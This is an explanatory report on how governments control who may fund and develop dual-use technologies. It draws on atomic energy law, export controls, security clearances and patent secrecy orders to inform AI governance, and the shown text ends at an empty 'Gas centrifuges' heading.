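# Governing Powerful Technologies by Controlling Who May Fund and Develop Them

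## How governments control who develops a technology

Access control here means any government measure that determines which people, firms or countries may develop a technology. Governments have applied such measures mostly to dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, and with widely varying strictness. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a federal commission ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the United States, so no private firm could own the material that fuels most reactors. Eighty years later, private firms pay for nearly all frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models from 2025, of which industry produced 87 and universities produced one. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI that year, while public contracts and grants totaled about $20.4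 billion from 2013 to 2024.

Controlling who develops a technology differs from regulating how people use or sell it. A workable test is whether a rule can leave a willing and competent developer without the permission or the means to start. Stanford HAI lists many recent laws that regulate use or sale. The Take It Down Act, which the United States enacted in May 2025, covers the distribution of intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones, but leaves anyone free to build an image generator. California's SB 53, from September 2025, comes closer to controlling development. It requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, but it does not bar anyone from developing AI. Trade rules can be harder to classify. A rule on selling chips abroad regulates sales, but if its purpose is to stop the buyer from training a model, it belongs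 with controls on who develops the technology.

### Money, people, permission and physical inputs

*AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten tools that the US government could use to shape AI under existing law, from research grants to antitrust suits. Most act on the money for the work, the people who do it, the permission to do it, or the physical inputs it needs.

Funding is the mildest way for a government to control who develops a technology. Agency officials choose which laboratories to fund, but a laboratory they turn down may still do the work if someone else will pay. How much control the government has over a project it funds depends on the arrangement. According to Fischer and colleagues, National Science Foundation grants give it little influence, while classified projects run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, give it a great deal. A government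 can also restrict investment by others. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of agencies under the Treasury secretary, reviews foreign stakes in American companies. The president can block a deal on its advice, as happened with several Chinese bids for American chip makers, and the company then has to find another backer.

Governments control who may work on a technology through security clearances and nationality rules. An employer with secret work nominates a worker, and a government agency investigates and decides whether to grant clearance. A worker who is refused cannot do that job, however skilled. For foreigners, the decision often comes earlier, when a student or engineer applies to the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security for a visa. Someone refused a visa cannot work in American laboratories but can still work in the field elsewhere.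 Fischer and colleagues thought visa vetting might prevent some espionage, but would also keep out talent that American firms and universities need.

Government permission takes two forms, licenses and secrecy orders. Under a licensing rule, a developer must apply to an agency and cannot legally proceed unless it grants a license. The Patent and Trademark Office, working with the defense agencies, can impose a secrecy order without a request for one when an inventor applies for a patent. The order forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Fischer and colleagues doubted that secrecy orders could do much about AI, because the orders apply only to patent applications and AI researchers post new results online almost at once.

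Physical inputs are the last of the four. After 1946, a researcher who wanted fissionable material had to apply to the Atomic Energy Commission, which could supply enough for research but never enough for a bomb, and could take the material back from anyone who misused it. For AI chips, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on dual-use goods. If BIS refuses, the would-be developer abroad must look for other chips, which are hard to find because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

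The most important difference between these methods is what work can continue after a refusal. Withholding money stops work only where the government is the main funder, which it isn't in AI. Security clearances restrict only people who want access to government secrets. A license requirement covers everyone within the country's jurisdiction, but officials have to find violators. Controlling a scarce input can stop even developers the government doesn't know about, as long as officials can find and count the input.

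### The legal terms

Classification is a legal status that limits information to people the government has authorized to see it. Under Executive Order 13526, which the White House issued in 2009, an official may classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must have classification authority. The government must own the information, control it, or have had it produced. The information must fall into one of the order's listed categories, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do. For example, a Navy engineer's report on how much noise a submarine makes could meet all four conditions. AI research that a company does with its own money ordinarily falls outside the system because it does not meet the ownership condition.

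The one large exception is Restricted Data, the US category for information on nuclear weapons and nuclear materials, which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Fischer and colleagues considered a similar rule for AI and judged it very unlikely unless national security concerns rose sharply, partly because many legal experts would think it unconstitutional.

A security clearance is a government finding that a named person may be given classified information. Under the 1995 executive order *Access to Classified Information*, an employee needs both a favorable finding from the agency head or a designated official and a "need-to-know", meaning that the job requires the particular information. An engineer who may read a submarine report therefore may not read warhead drawings unless the job also requires those.

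A license is official permission without which an activity is illegal. In 1946, the U.S. Congress required licenses for transfers of natural uranium, which it treated less strictly than plutonium or enriched uranium. A mining company could own the ore it dug, but it needed a license from the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver more than a negligible amount to a refinery or anyone else.

An export control is a rule that requires a license to send listed goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or people. For example, an American firm needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship listed AI chips to a customer in China.

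A "deemed export" is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation *§ 734.13 Export* counts such releases as exports, along with shipments out of the country. *Deemed Export*, staff guidance from the national laboratory SLAC, says a release can happen through letting someone read specifications, discussing them, or hands-on training. So an engineer in Texas who shows a controlled design to a colleague from India on a work visa has exported it to India under this rule. The rule no longer applies if the colleague becomes a permanent resident or citizen, according to BIS's guidance *Deemed exports*.

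In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended this logic to AI models. It ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to get a license before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic withdrew the models from all users, including Americans. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The episode did not settle whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a prompt into a model and gets a reply, a question raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. If this counts as an export, rules written for blueprints and machine tools can apply to foreigners' conversations with chatbots.

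### Comparing AI with earlier technologies

Policymakers and researchers regularly look to precedents, most often nuclear ones. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), from the research organization RAND, makes the broadest recent comparison, covering AI, nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose the last four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance. His scoring of them, slightly reworded, follows.

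| Technology | Risky for safety or security | Dual use | Hard for newcomers to develop | Has physical assets to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The "No" under dual use for genetic engineering looks odd today. Vermeer was describing policy around 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar in California to set terms for resuming experiments they had voluntarily halted. He also left biological weapons out of the comparison.

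Vermeer drew three themes from the four histories. The first is consensus on the danger and the norms that follow. Biologists observed their moratorium in the 1970s because a fairly small community agreed on a narrow set of safety risks. Later calls for a moratorium on editing human embryos ran into ethical disputes among many more parties, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from edited embryos. The second theme is the difference between physical and non-physical assets. Dozens of countries could have built or acquired nuclear weapons, but only ten did, which Vermeer counts as a success. The controls behind that success focused on things inspectors can monitor, such as fissionable material, weapons tests and missiles. Nobody could recover nuclear secrets once they leaked. Encryption had no comparable physical material to control, and export controls failed to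 keep strong products from motivated users. The third theme is partnership between government and private developers. Vermeer's best case is the Internet, where the government paid for early research, was an important early customer, and then deliberately handed control to private bodies.

The physical-assets theme seems the most reliable of the three, because an observer can tell in advance whether an input is scarce and easy to track. Consensus is harder to use as a guide. According to Vermeer, agreement between the US government and academic cryptographers around 1979 made early controls on encryption workable, and the controls failed once the agreement broke down. But commercial demand for encryption was growing rapidly in the same years. The loss of consensus may have been as much a result of that demand as a cause of the failure, and four cases are too few to tell.

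Vermeer's advice on AI therefore depends on what dangerous AI requires. If it continues to need large resources and physical assets that governments can monitor, parts of the nuclear model may fit. If people can eventually build dangerous models cheaply on general-purpose computers, governments may be unable to control the hardware, and aggressive attempts to do so could repeat the encryption fight. He suggests that the geneticists' norm-building would then be a better guide.

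Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy have raised several objections, which she collects:

- Nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. A strict control on it would therefore hit far more legitimate work.
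- AI consists largely of software, which is hard to detect and easy to copy. Even the comparison between chips and uranium has limits, since chips give off no radiation, and a trained model that leaks can spread in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel.
- Private companies lead AI development. States ran nuclear development from early on.
- Governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is, and there has been no Hiroshima to settle the argument.
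- AI changes faster than institutions can respond.

The effects of nuclear policy in the 1940s are also hard to determine, because nuclear weapons were invented only once, during a world war, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy.

Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the analogy is still useful. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss seriously, because statesmen once considered putting atomic energy under international control. It also provides examples of what to avoid. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for such control, failed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance, and a plan for AI that froze one country's lead would invite the same objection. On this view, it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work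 for AI.

That reply is partly fair, but it makes the analogy too hard to challenge. If similarities and differences are both instructive, no fact about AI could count against making the comparison, and readers still need another way to tell which lessons apply to AI. Hatz's selection of works also favors the analogy. She left out those that discuss the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, which probably excluded some of its sharper critics.

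*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in the journal Issues in Science and Technology, argues that postwar nuclear secrecy cut off legitimate research, held back private investment and gave officials a tool to use against their critics, yet did not stop the Soviet Union from building its bombs. Earlier, when American physicists voluntarily began withholding papers on fission, Soviet physicists noticed the gap in the journals and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible. Anyone who wants to apply nuclear controls to AI should consider these results as well as the fact that few states have nuclear weapons.

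A single precedent is therefore weak evidence. Asking the same questions of several cases can provide stronger evidence, and the RAND comparison and the nuclear review together suggest five such questions.

1. What did the government control? Money, people, permission and physical inputs fail in different ways, and the record on encryption gives reason to expect trouble wherever the controlled thing is knowledge or software.
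2. Who decided, and under what law? This includes whether the researchers and firms concerned had any say, and whether they agreed that the danger was real.
3. Who was shut out? The people a rule excludes are often not the people it was aimed at, as Anthropic's American customers found in June 2026.
4. What did it cost, in research not done, sales lost to foreign competitors, talent that went elsewhere, or trust in the government?
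5. How long did it hold, and what ended it: a leak, a rival's independent discovery, a court, commercial pressure, or a decision by the government itself?

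## Atomic energy: a state monopoly, then licenses

From 1942 the US government was in practice the country's only developer of atomic energy, and from 1946 the law allowed almost no others. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors under license, but the government kept its monopoly on weapons and, for another ten years, on the ownership of reactor fuel.

The basic science was never part of the monopoly. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official Energy Department history, recounts that two chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus just before Christmas 1938. Niels Bohr told a physics conference in Washington about it the next month. By March 1940 researchers at Columbia and Minnesota had shown that the isotope split by slow neutrons is uranium-235, which makes up about 1 part in 140 of natural uranium. But nobody had enough uranium-235 for a bomb, or enough plutonium,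 which forms in a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons. Making enough of either required enormous plants.

### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants on December 28, 1942. The report he received from the science administrator Vannevar Bush itemized about $500 million in costs. The government eventually invested more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Army's Corps of Engineers ran the work through a unit given a deliberately nondescript name, the Manhattan Engineer District.

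The money for the Manhattan Project came out of the Army's budget. Patterson (1945), then under secretary of war, explained in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that his department drew on the Corps of Engineers' appropriations and on a budget line called "Expediting Production". When it needed more, officials told a House subcommittee in closed session that a secret project accounted for the large requests. By early 1944 the diverted money was no longer enough, and the administration asked Congress for $800 million. *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Statecraft's interview with the congressional reporter Catie Edmondson, describes how officials briefed seven or eight legislators, who put the sum into a military spending bill under the "expediting production" heading. Edmondson searched the record of the floor debates and found nobody asking about it.

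A few members of Congress did ask about the atomic project. The War Department refused to let Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime waste visit the plutonium site at Pasco, Washington. Congressman Albert Engel, who sat on the subcommittee that approved the Army's money, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel he had been indiscreet to dictate a letter on the subject to a stenographer, then recommended that the department show him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads to satisfy him "for the time being". By then the department had spent $1.2 billion on the project.

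The Manhattan Project employed so many people that it was hard to overlook. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used a once-secret personnel report to put the peak at 125,310 workers in June 1944. Turnover was so high (about 20 percent a month in construction at the Washington site) that total hiring reached roughly 610,000 by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb before it was used.

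Very few of the workers knew what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, had supervisors tell each worker only what the job required, and nobody could travel between sites without his permission. The physicists disliked this. J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, insisted on weekly colloquia because he thought hard problems needed open discussion, but the Nuclear Museum notes that this openness did not extend outside the laboratory. Many workers elsewhere learned the purpose of their jobs from radio reports about Hiroshima, according to Atomic Archive. Information still leaked. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports the number of leak cases that counterintelligence agents handled, taken from the project's declassified official history.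 The federation regards the project as the template for later secret programs, with their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

Groves wanted control of the raw material too. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium jointly outside their own territories. Its most important supplier was the Belgian Congo. A Belgian note in the State Department's published papers records a contract for ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide. In December 1945 Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's member nations controlled 97 percent of the output of countries then producing uranium. His policy was to mine the richest deposits as fast as possible, and he hoped to exhaust the Congo's within ten years. State Department minutes show that he also told British and American officials he had no evidence of high-grade ore in the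 Soviet Union. The minutes also record a statement that the Soviet Union's low-grade ore would need "a revolution in extraction technique".

The government's last wartime method was to patent the bomb. Wellerstein, in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*, counts more than 5,600 inventions that the project's patent office had recorded by January 1947, and about 2,100 patent applications that it filed in secret. An old emergency statute allowed the Patent Office to lock these applications in a vault without examining them. The government wanted to own the patents to everything from ore processing to detonators so that no scientist or contractor could use one to influence atomic policy. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to do that with his rights in the first reactors, but he signed them over when Groves made him choose between doing so and leaving the project.

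Wellerstein told the public radio station WVIA (2008) that the patent applications broke the project's own security rules because they did not use code names or split the information into compartments. Anyone who got into the vault would have found the whole project described in plain language.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

All of this depended on wartime powers and the president's backing. The first bill to give atomic energy a permanent legal basis, which Groves and Bush supported, stalled in the Senate, and Congress passed a different one in July 1946. Truman, by then president, signed it on August 1.

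The new Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's plants, materials, patents and secrets. It owned all fissionable material and was the only lawful owner of any plant that could make such material in significant amounts. Contractors could run these plants for the commission, subject to frequent inspections. A university could own a small experimental facility if the commission judged that the facility could not produce enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time.

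The act allowed a company to apply for a license to use atomic energy once the commission had reported to Congress on that use and ninety days had passed. But Congress barred licenses for any activity that also produced fissionable material, with exceptions only for research and for the commission's own contractors. A reactor running on ordinary uranium inevitably makes plutonium, a fissionable material, so the clause shut private companies out of generating electricity, the most obvious commercial use.

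Restricted Data included "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. Since the definition did not depend on who produced the data, it could later cover private work on centrifuges and fusion. Disclosing such data with intent to injure the United States was punishable by death, but only if a jury recommended it. Companies with contracts or licenses had to agree in writing not to give employees access to Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated each person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the commission had approved access. Oppenheimer lost his clearance through the same kind of vetting in 1954.

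The act also abolished patents on inventions useful solely for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Anyone who invented something useful for either purpose had to describe it to the commission, normally within sixty days, unless a patent application already did so. The commission could make holders of patents on peaceful inventions license them to others at a reasonable royalty. Compensation could take years. Glenn Seaborg's team had done most of its basic plutonium chemistry before it had a government contract, and the inventors did not settle with the commission until 1955, for $100,000 each, according to Wellerstein.

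The commission's five members answered to the president and needed Senate confirmation. A military liaison committee could take its objections to the secretaries of war and the navy, and from there to the president, but it could not give the commission orders. Congress also required the commission to keep a joint congressional committee of eighteen members "fully and currently informed", a marked change from Engel's treatment eighteen months earlier.

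The act hurt the British more than anyone in Washington. Gosling notes that they had sent scientists to every Manhattan Project facility. In July 1945, according to the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, they had also agreed that all the Trust's uranium should go to American weapons while the war lasted, even though this left them with no reserve. The act then prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Together with the penalties for disclosing Restricted Data, this ended cooperation on weapons too. *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an encyclopedia article, describes a substantial rift between the two countries. Britain built its own bomb and tested it off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

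### Private reactors under the 1954 Act

By 1954 the monopoly protected much less than it had in 1946. Both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs. American utilities and manufacturers wanted to build reactors, and President Eisenhower had offered other countries help with civilian atomic energy under the slogan Atoms for Peace. The U.S. Congress responded with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which separated reactors from weapons. The act let private firms own and operate reactors under license and limited the patent ban to inventions useful only in weapons. It also let the president authorize sharing Restricted Data on reactors with other governments, and some facts about weapons, such as their size, weight and effects, with allies. Full weapons cooperation with Britain resumed only in 1958.

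Companies that wanted to build reactors first had to learn what the government knew, but much of reactor engineering was still Restricted Data, so the commission introduced access permits. A company with a permit could study secret reports relevant to its business, provided that the employees who read them had passed an investigation. Under the 1954 act, the Civil Service Commission, which vetted federal employees, carried out most of these investigations and referred a case to the FBI if doubts about loyalty came up. With a permit, a company could judge whether a reactor was worth building before applying to build one. A firm whose engineers could not get clearance therefore started well behind its competitors.

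The next steps were a construction permit and then an operating license, and the Power Reactor Development Company went through both. In January 1956 the company, a group led by the utility Detroit Edison, applied to build an experimental reactor near Monroe, Michigan, that would make more plutonium than the fuel it burned. It applied under the act's provision for research and development because the commission could grant an ordinary commercial license only for a type of reactor it had found to have "practical value", and it had not made that finding for any type. In June the commission's safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site. The commission issued the construction permit anyway in August, reasoning that the company could resolve the open questions while it built.

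Labor unions challenged the permit. A federal appeals court sided with them in 1960, reasoning that the commission needed a firm finding of safety before it let anyone spend millions on a plant near a large city. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1961, holding that the commission could postpone the full finding until the company asked to operate the reactor, and that the company bore the risk of a refusal. The company got its operating license in 1963, seven years after its application. The unions' objection was also practical, because an agency will find it hard to refuse a license after a company has spent years and a fortune on a plant, whatever the agency's formal powers.

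Under the 1954 act, the United States still owned all enriched uranium and plutonium in private hands, including the fuel in licensed reactors. A reactor owner leased fuel from the commission, paid extra for what the reactor consumed, and handed over any plutonium it produced for a "fair price" that the commission set. In a war or a national emergency, the commission could take the fuel back or run the plant itself. So the government controlled licensed companies in a second way, as their only fuel supplier and the only buyer of their plutonium. Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in 1964.

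Licensing shut out far fewer people than the monopoly had. Americans who met the safety rules could generally get a license, but foreigners could not, because the act prohibited reactor licenses for any company the commission believed was owned or controlled by a foreigner or foreign government. The commission could also refuse an applicant if it thought a license would be "inimical to the common defense and security", and it had to ask the attorney general whether a commercial license would help create a monopoly. The commission was in an awkward position because it promoted the reactors whose safety it judged. In 1974 Congress dissolved it and divided its work between a regulatory agency and a research agency, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Energy Commission Is Established*.

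### The Soviet bomb

After 1945, the main purpose of the secrecy system was to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union for as long as possible. A 1949 US intelligence report put the most likely date of a first Soviet weapon at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at 1950. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, within months of the report and about four years before the most likely date.

Espionage accounts for part of the error. In 1944, officials wrote in the project's internal history that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount" of information. Aftergood (2014) points out in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that this was wrong. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had been passing design information to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki.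 Dividing up the work had hidden the design from half a million laborers and clerks, but it could not hide it from the people who had to create it, such as Fuchs.

Open information also helped the Soviet bomb project. Soviet physicists had read the fission papers published before the war, and the US government published a general account of its own project in August 1945. In a 2019 book excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Rosenthal and Stern argue that the greatest secret was that a bomb could work, which the bombing of Hiroshima revealed. They also credit the Soviet Union's many capable scientists and engineers, who could put stolen information to use.

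Soviet effort probably mattered most, as a rough comparison with Britain suggests. British scientists had worked on the American project and had legally learned much of what Soviet spies stole. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and took more than five and a half years. The Soviet Union began its crash program in August 1945 and took four. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was short of money and its government felt less urgency, but money and urgency are part of a state's effort. Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet program used about 600,000 people, close to the American total. Stolen drawings could save them from false starts, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors to produce plutonium.

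Groves's ore policy had a weakness, because his 97 percent counted only countries that were already producing uranium. The Soviet Union opened or expanded mines in Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Central Asia, and accepted poor ore and high costs that no commercial buyer would have tolerated. Uranium is fairly common, and a large state that wants it badly enough can find some. The first attempt to control the bomb through its raw material therefore failed against the Soviet Union, as secrecy did, and for a similar reason.

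### Slower spread than forecast

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, analysts expected other countries to follow quickly. In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who manages grants on nuclear risk, compares several of their forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1949: first Soviet bomb most likely by mid-1953 | Test in August 1949 |
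| Defense Secretary McNamara, 1963: eight more states might have the bomb by 1973 | Two did, China and Israel |
| President Kennedy, 1963: 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s | Nine states have nuclear weapons today |
| CIA, after India's 1974 test: ten more states had the potential and the incentive | Three built weapons: Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea |

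American analysts underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could build a bomb, then overestimated how many other governments would want to build one. South Africa later dismantled its six weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up those they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

One explanation is that controls on material worked where secrecy did not. Rosenthal and Stern call secrecy a waning asset, because countries industrialize and information spreads. Getting enriched uranium or plutonium remains the hardest step in making a weapon, so governments concentrated their controls there. After India's test, the main exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear goods that they would sell only to buyers who accepted international inspections, and they formed a suppliers' group to coordinate their rules. These controls had a narrower target than Groves's, since uranium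 ore occurs in many places but enrichment and reprocessing plants are large, specialized and few.

Some facts fit this explanation poorly. North Korea, among the world's poorest states, obtained the material. Inspectors missed secret work in Iraq, Romania and North Korea until the 1990s. The United States itself spread nuclear facilities abroad through Atoms for Peace. And according to Asterisk, about two dozen countries keep part of the capability to make a bomb but have not built one, which a shortage of material cannot explain.

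Robichaud's own explanation is political: most governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb. The United States protected allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed the ambitions of its own allies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made cheating dangerous. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring the weapons may have mattered more than any of these. He admits that the treaty was weak at first, "more signal than barrier", and that France, China, India, Israel and several other states stayed out. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, add that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread.

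For rich, technically advanced countries, the political explanation is clearly the better of the two. Four such countries on McNamara's list of eight, Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany, never built a bomb, although he had listed them because he thought they could. Australia, Japan and West Germany had American protection. Sweden was neutral, so an alliance cannot explain its decision, and cost or the growing norm may have mattered more there.

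Controls on material did more against states with money and ambition but little industry, such as Libya, which had to buy its equipment abroad and gave up its program in 2004. Even there, the effect of controls overlaps with the government's own choice to do without the bomb, because that choice depends partly on what the bomb would cost, and export controls and inspections raised the cost. They also slowed the work, which gave other governments more time to notice it and apply pressure. Pakistan was determined enough to build the bomb despite the same export controls. It bought much of what it needed through an illicit network, and it had a nuclear-armed neighbor that no ally had promised to fight.

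## Private research made secret by government order

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government order any patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even if the government paid nothing toward the work. The Act, in force since February 1952, made permanent a power that Congress had first granted during the two world wars. It covers every field of technology but applies only to people who seek a patent, while the Restricted Data rules for nuclear work also apply to people who don't.

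### How a secrecy order works

Staff at the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen every patent application on arrival. Under USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of the examiners' manual, they refer any application whose disclosure might affect national security to the defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must order that the application be kept secret. The office restated this duty in the Federal Register (2026).

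The order covers the invention as well as the application. Under the strictest type, the inventor may not publish an article about the invention or show it to an investor without the commissioner's written consent, though the Patent Office often attaches a permit that relaxes this. A milder type, for technology with military or space uses, mainly prevents unlawful exports and lets the owner seek patents in 18 friendly countries. Another type lets companies that have a security agreement with the Pentagon handle the invention like other classified material. Inventors who have already described the invention to an American must warn that person about the order. If they described it to a foreigner, they must send the Patent Office that person's name and address and not tell the person about the order.

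An examiner with a security clearance continues to examine the application on paper. If the invention deserves a patent, the office tells the applicant and suspends the application until the order ends. An order lasts a year, but the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency reports that the national interest still requires secrecy, with no limit on renewals. Anyone who knowingly breaks an order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The inventor can also lose the right to a patent and all claims against the government. Inventors cannot avoid an order simply by applying abroad first, because an invention made in the United States needs a license for any foreign filing until six months after the American filing.

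An inventor who objects to a secrecy order must first petition the commissioner of patents. If the commissioner refuses, the inventor has sixty days to appeal to the secretary of commerce, whose department includes the Patent Office. Under the U.S. Code chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the commissioner may rescind an order once the agency that requested it reports that disclosure would no longer do harm, so in practice the inventor has to persuade that agency. The chapter does not provide for a court to decide whether the secrecy is justified.

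Once the patent office has found an invention patentable, an inventor under a secrecy order can ask the agency to pay for the damage and for any government use. If they cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Few such claims look easy to win. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* describes the case of an inventor named Constant, who claimed to have lost financing, licensing deals and the chance to give demonstrations. In 1980 the Court of Claims accepted these as valid grounds for a suit, but after the trial Constant received nothing because the evidence of damage was speculative. An inventor who may not show a product to customers can rarely prove what those customers would have paid for it. In 1994 a federal appeals court also ruled out the alternative of claiming that the government had taken private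 property under the Fifth Amendment.

### Orders in force

At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the latest official count in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which compiles the Patent Office's figures by fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
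| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

*Your patent sucks*, a video about the secrecy orders, puts the total a year later at 6,543, with 18 new orders on private inventors. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports about 50 orders a year out of 600,000 applications. That fits 2020 but is far too low for 2024, when there were 356 orders, 281 of them requested by the Navy and the Air Force.

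Private inventors, meaning people who are neither government employees nor contractors, received 76 of the 674 new orders in these five years, or about one in nine. So most of the time the government is keeping secret something it paid for or has a stake in. The share varies a good deal, however, and in 2018 private inventors received 43 of 85 new orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018).

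### The wartime orders and later invention

The best evidence on how secrecy orders affect research comes from the Second World War. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports about 11,200 wartime orders, roughly one for every 25 patents filed. The rate between 2005 and 2015 was about one in 5,000. The wartime orders covered many subjects, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Reviewers from four agencies read the applications, and a single recommendation for secrecy was enough for an order. Inventors could not appeal. On November 30, 1945, the Patent Office lifted nearly all the orders at once, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

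The reviewers had picked out the more important inventions, so a simple comparison of secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Gross relied instead on the mass release, by which time an invention from 1940 could have spent five years under an order and one from the spring of 1945 only months. He compared secret patents filed between July 1940 and June 1945 with others from the same technical class and filing year, then checked whether the longest-held patents did worse against their contemporaries than the briefly held ones did. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which the mass release did not cover.

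Gross's main measure was whether any later patent, up to 1979, cited the invention. Across all owners, he found no clear difference between secret patents filed in 1940 and those filed in 1945. But among owners without contracts from the government's wartime research office, the 1945 patents were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited, after adjusting for citations to other patents from the same years. Patents that reviewers had considered and cleared showed no such pattern, so the secrecy itself probably caused the difference. Contractors' patents showed no effect either, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones. Gross interprets this as the loss of a generation of follow-on inventions, after which interest recovered.

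He found similar effects on use. New technical words from the titles of patents held secret since 1940 appeared in fewer later titles than words from open patents, but words from the secret patents of 1943 and 1944 did not show this gap. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogs for 1944 and 1946, compared with about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents. That difference had disappeared by 1949. The effect on companies lasted longer: those with a large share of their applications under secrecy orders were less likely to patent in the same field after the war, even in the late 1950s. Small firms and firms without government contracts accounted for most of this effect.

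The orders also seem to have kept inventions secret. Words from the secret patents did not become more common in other patents and in books until 1945, when the Patent Office lifted the orders. Ordinary military classification was operating at the same time, so the secrecy was not due to the orders alone.

The study has other limits. Patents listed their citations only from February 1947, so Gross could not count earlier ones, and he could identify only about three quarters of the orders. Firms that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, although he thinks they more likely cut their research, because small firms reacted most. He also could not establish how much the orders harmed American invention overall. The harm may have been modest, since the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Nearly all these orders ended within about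 five years, but orders today can be renewed without limit. An inventor now risks a delay closer to that of two wartime cryptography applications, which became patents only in 2000.

### Gas centrifuges

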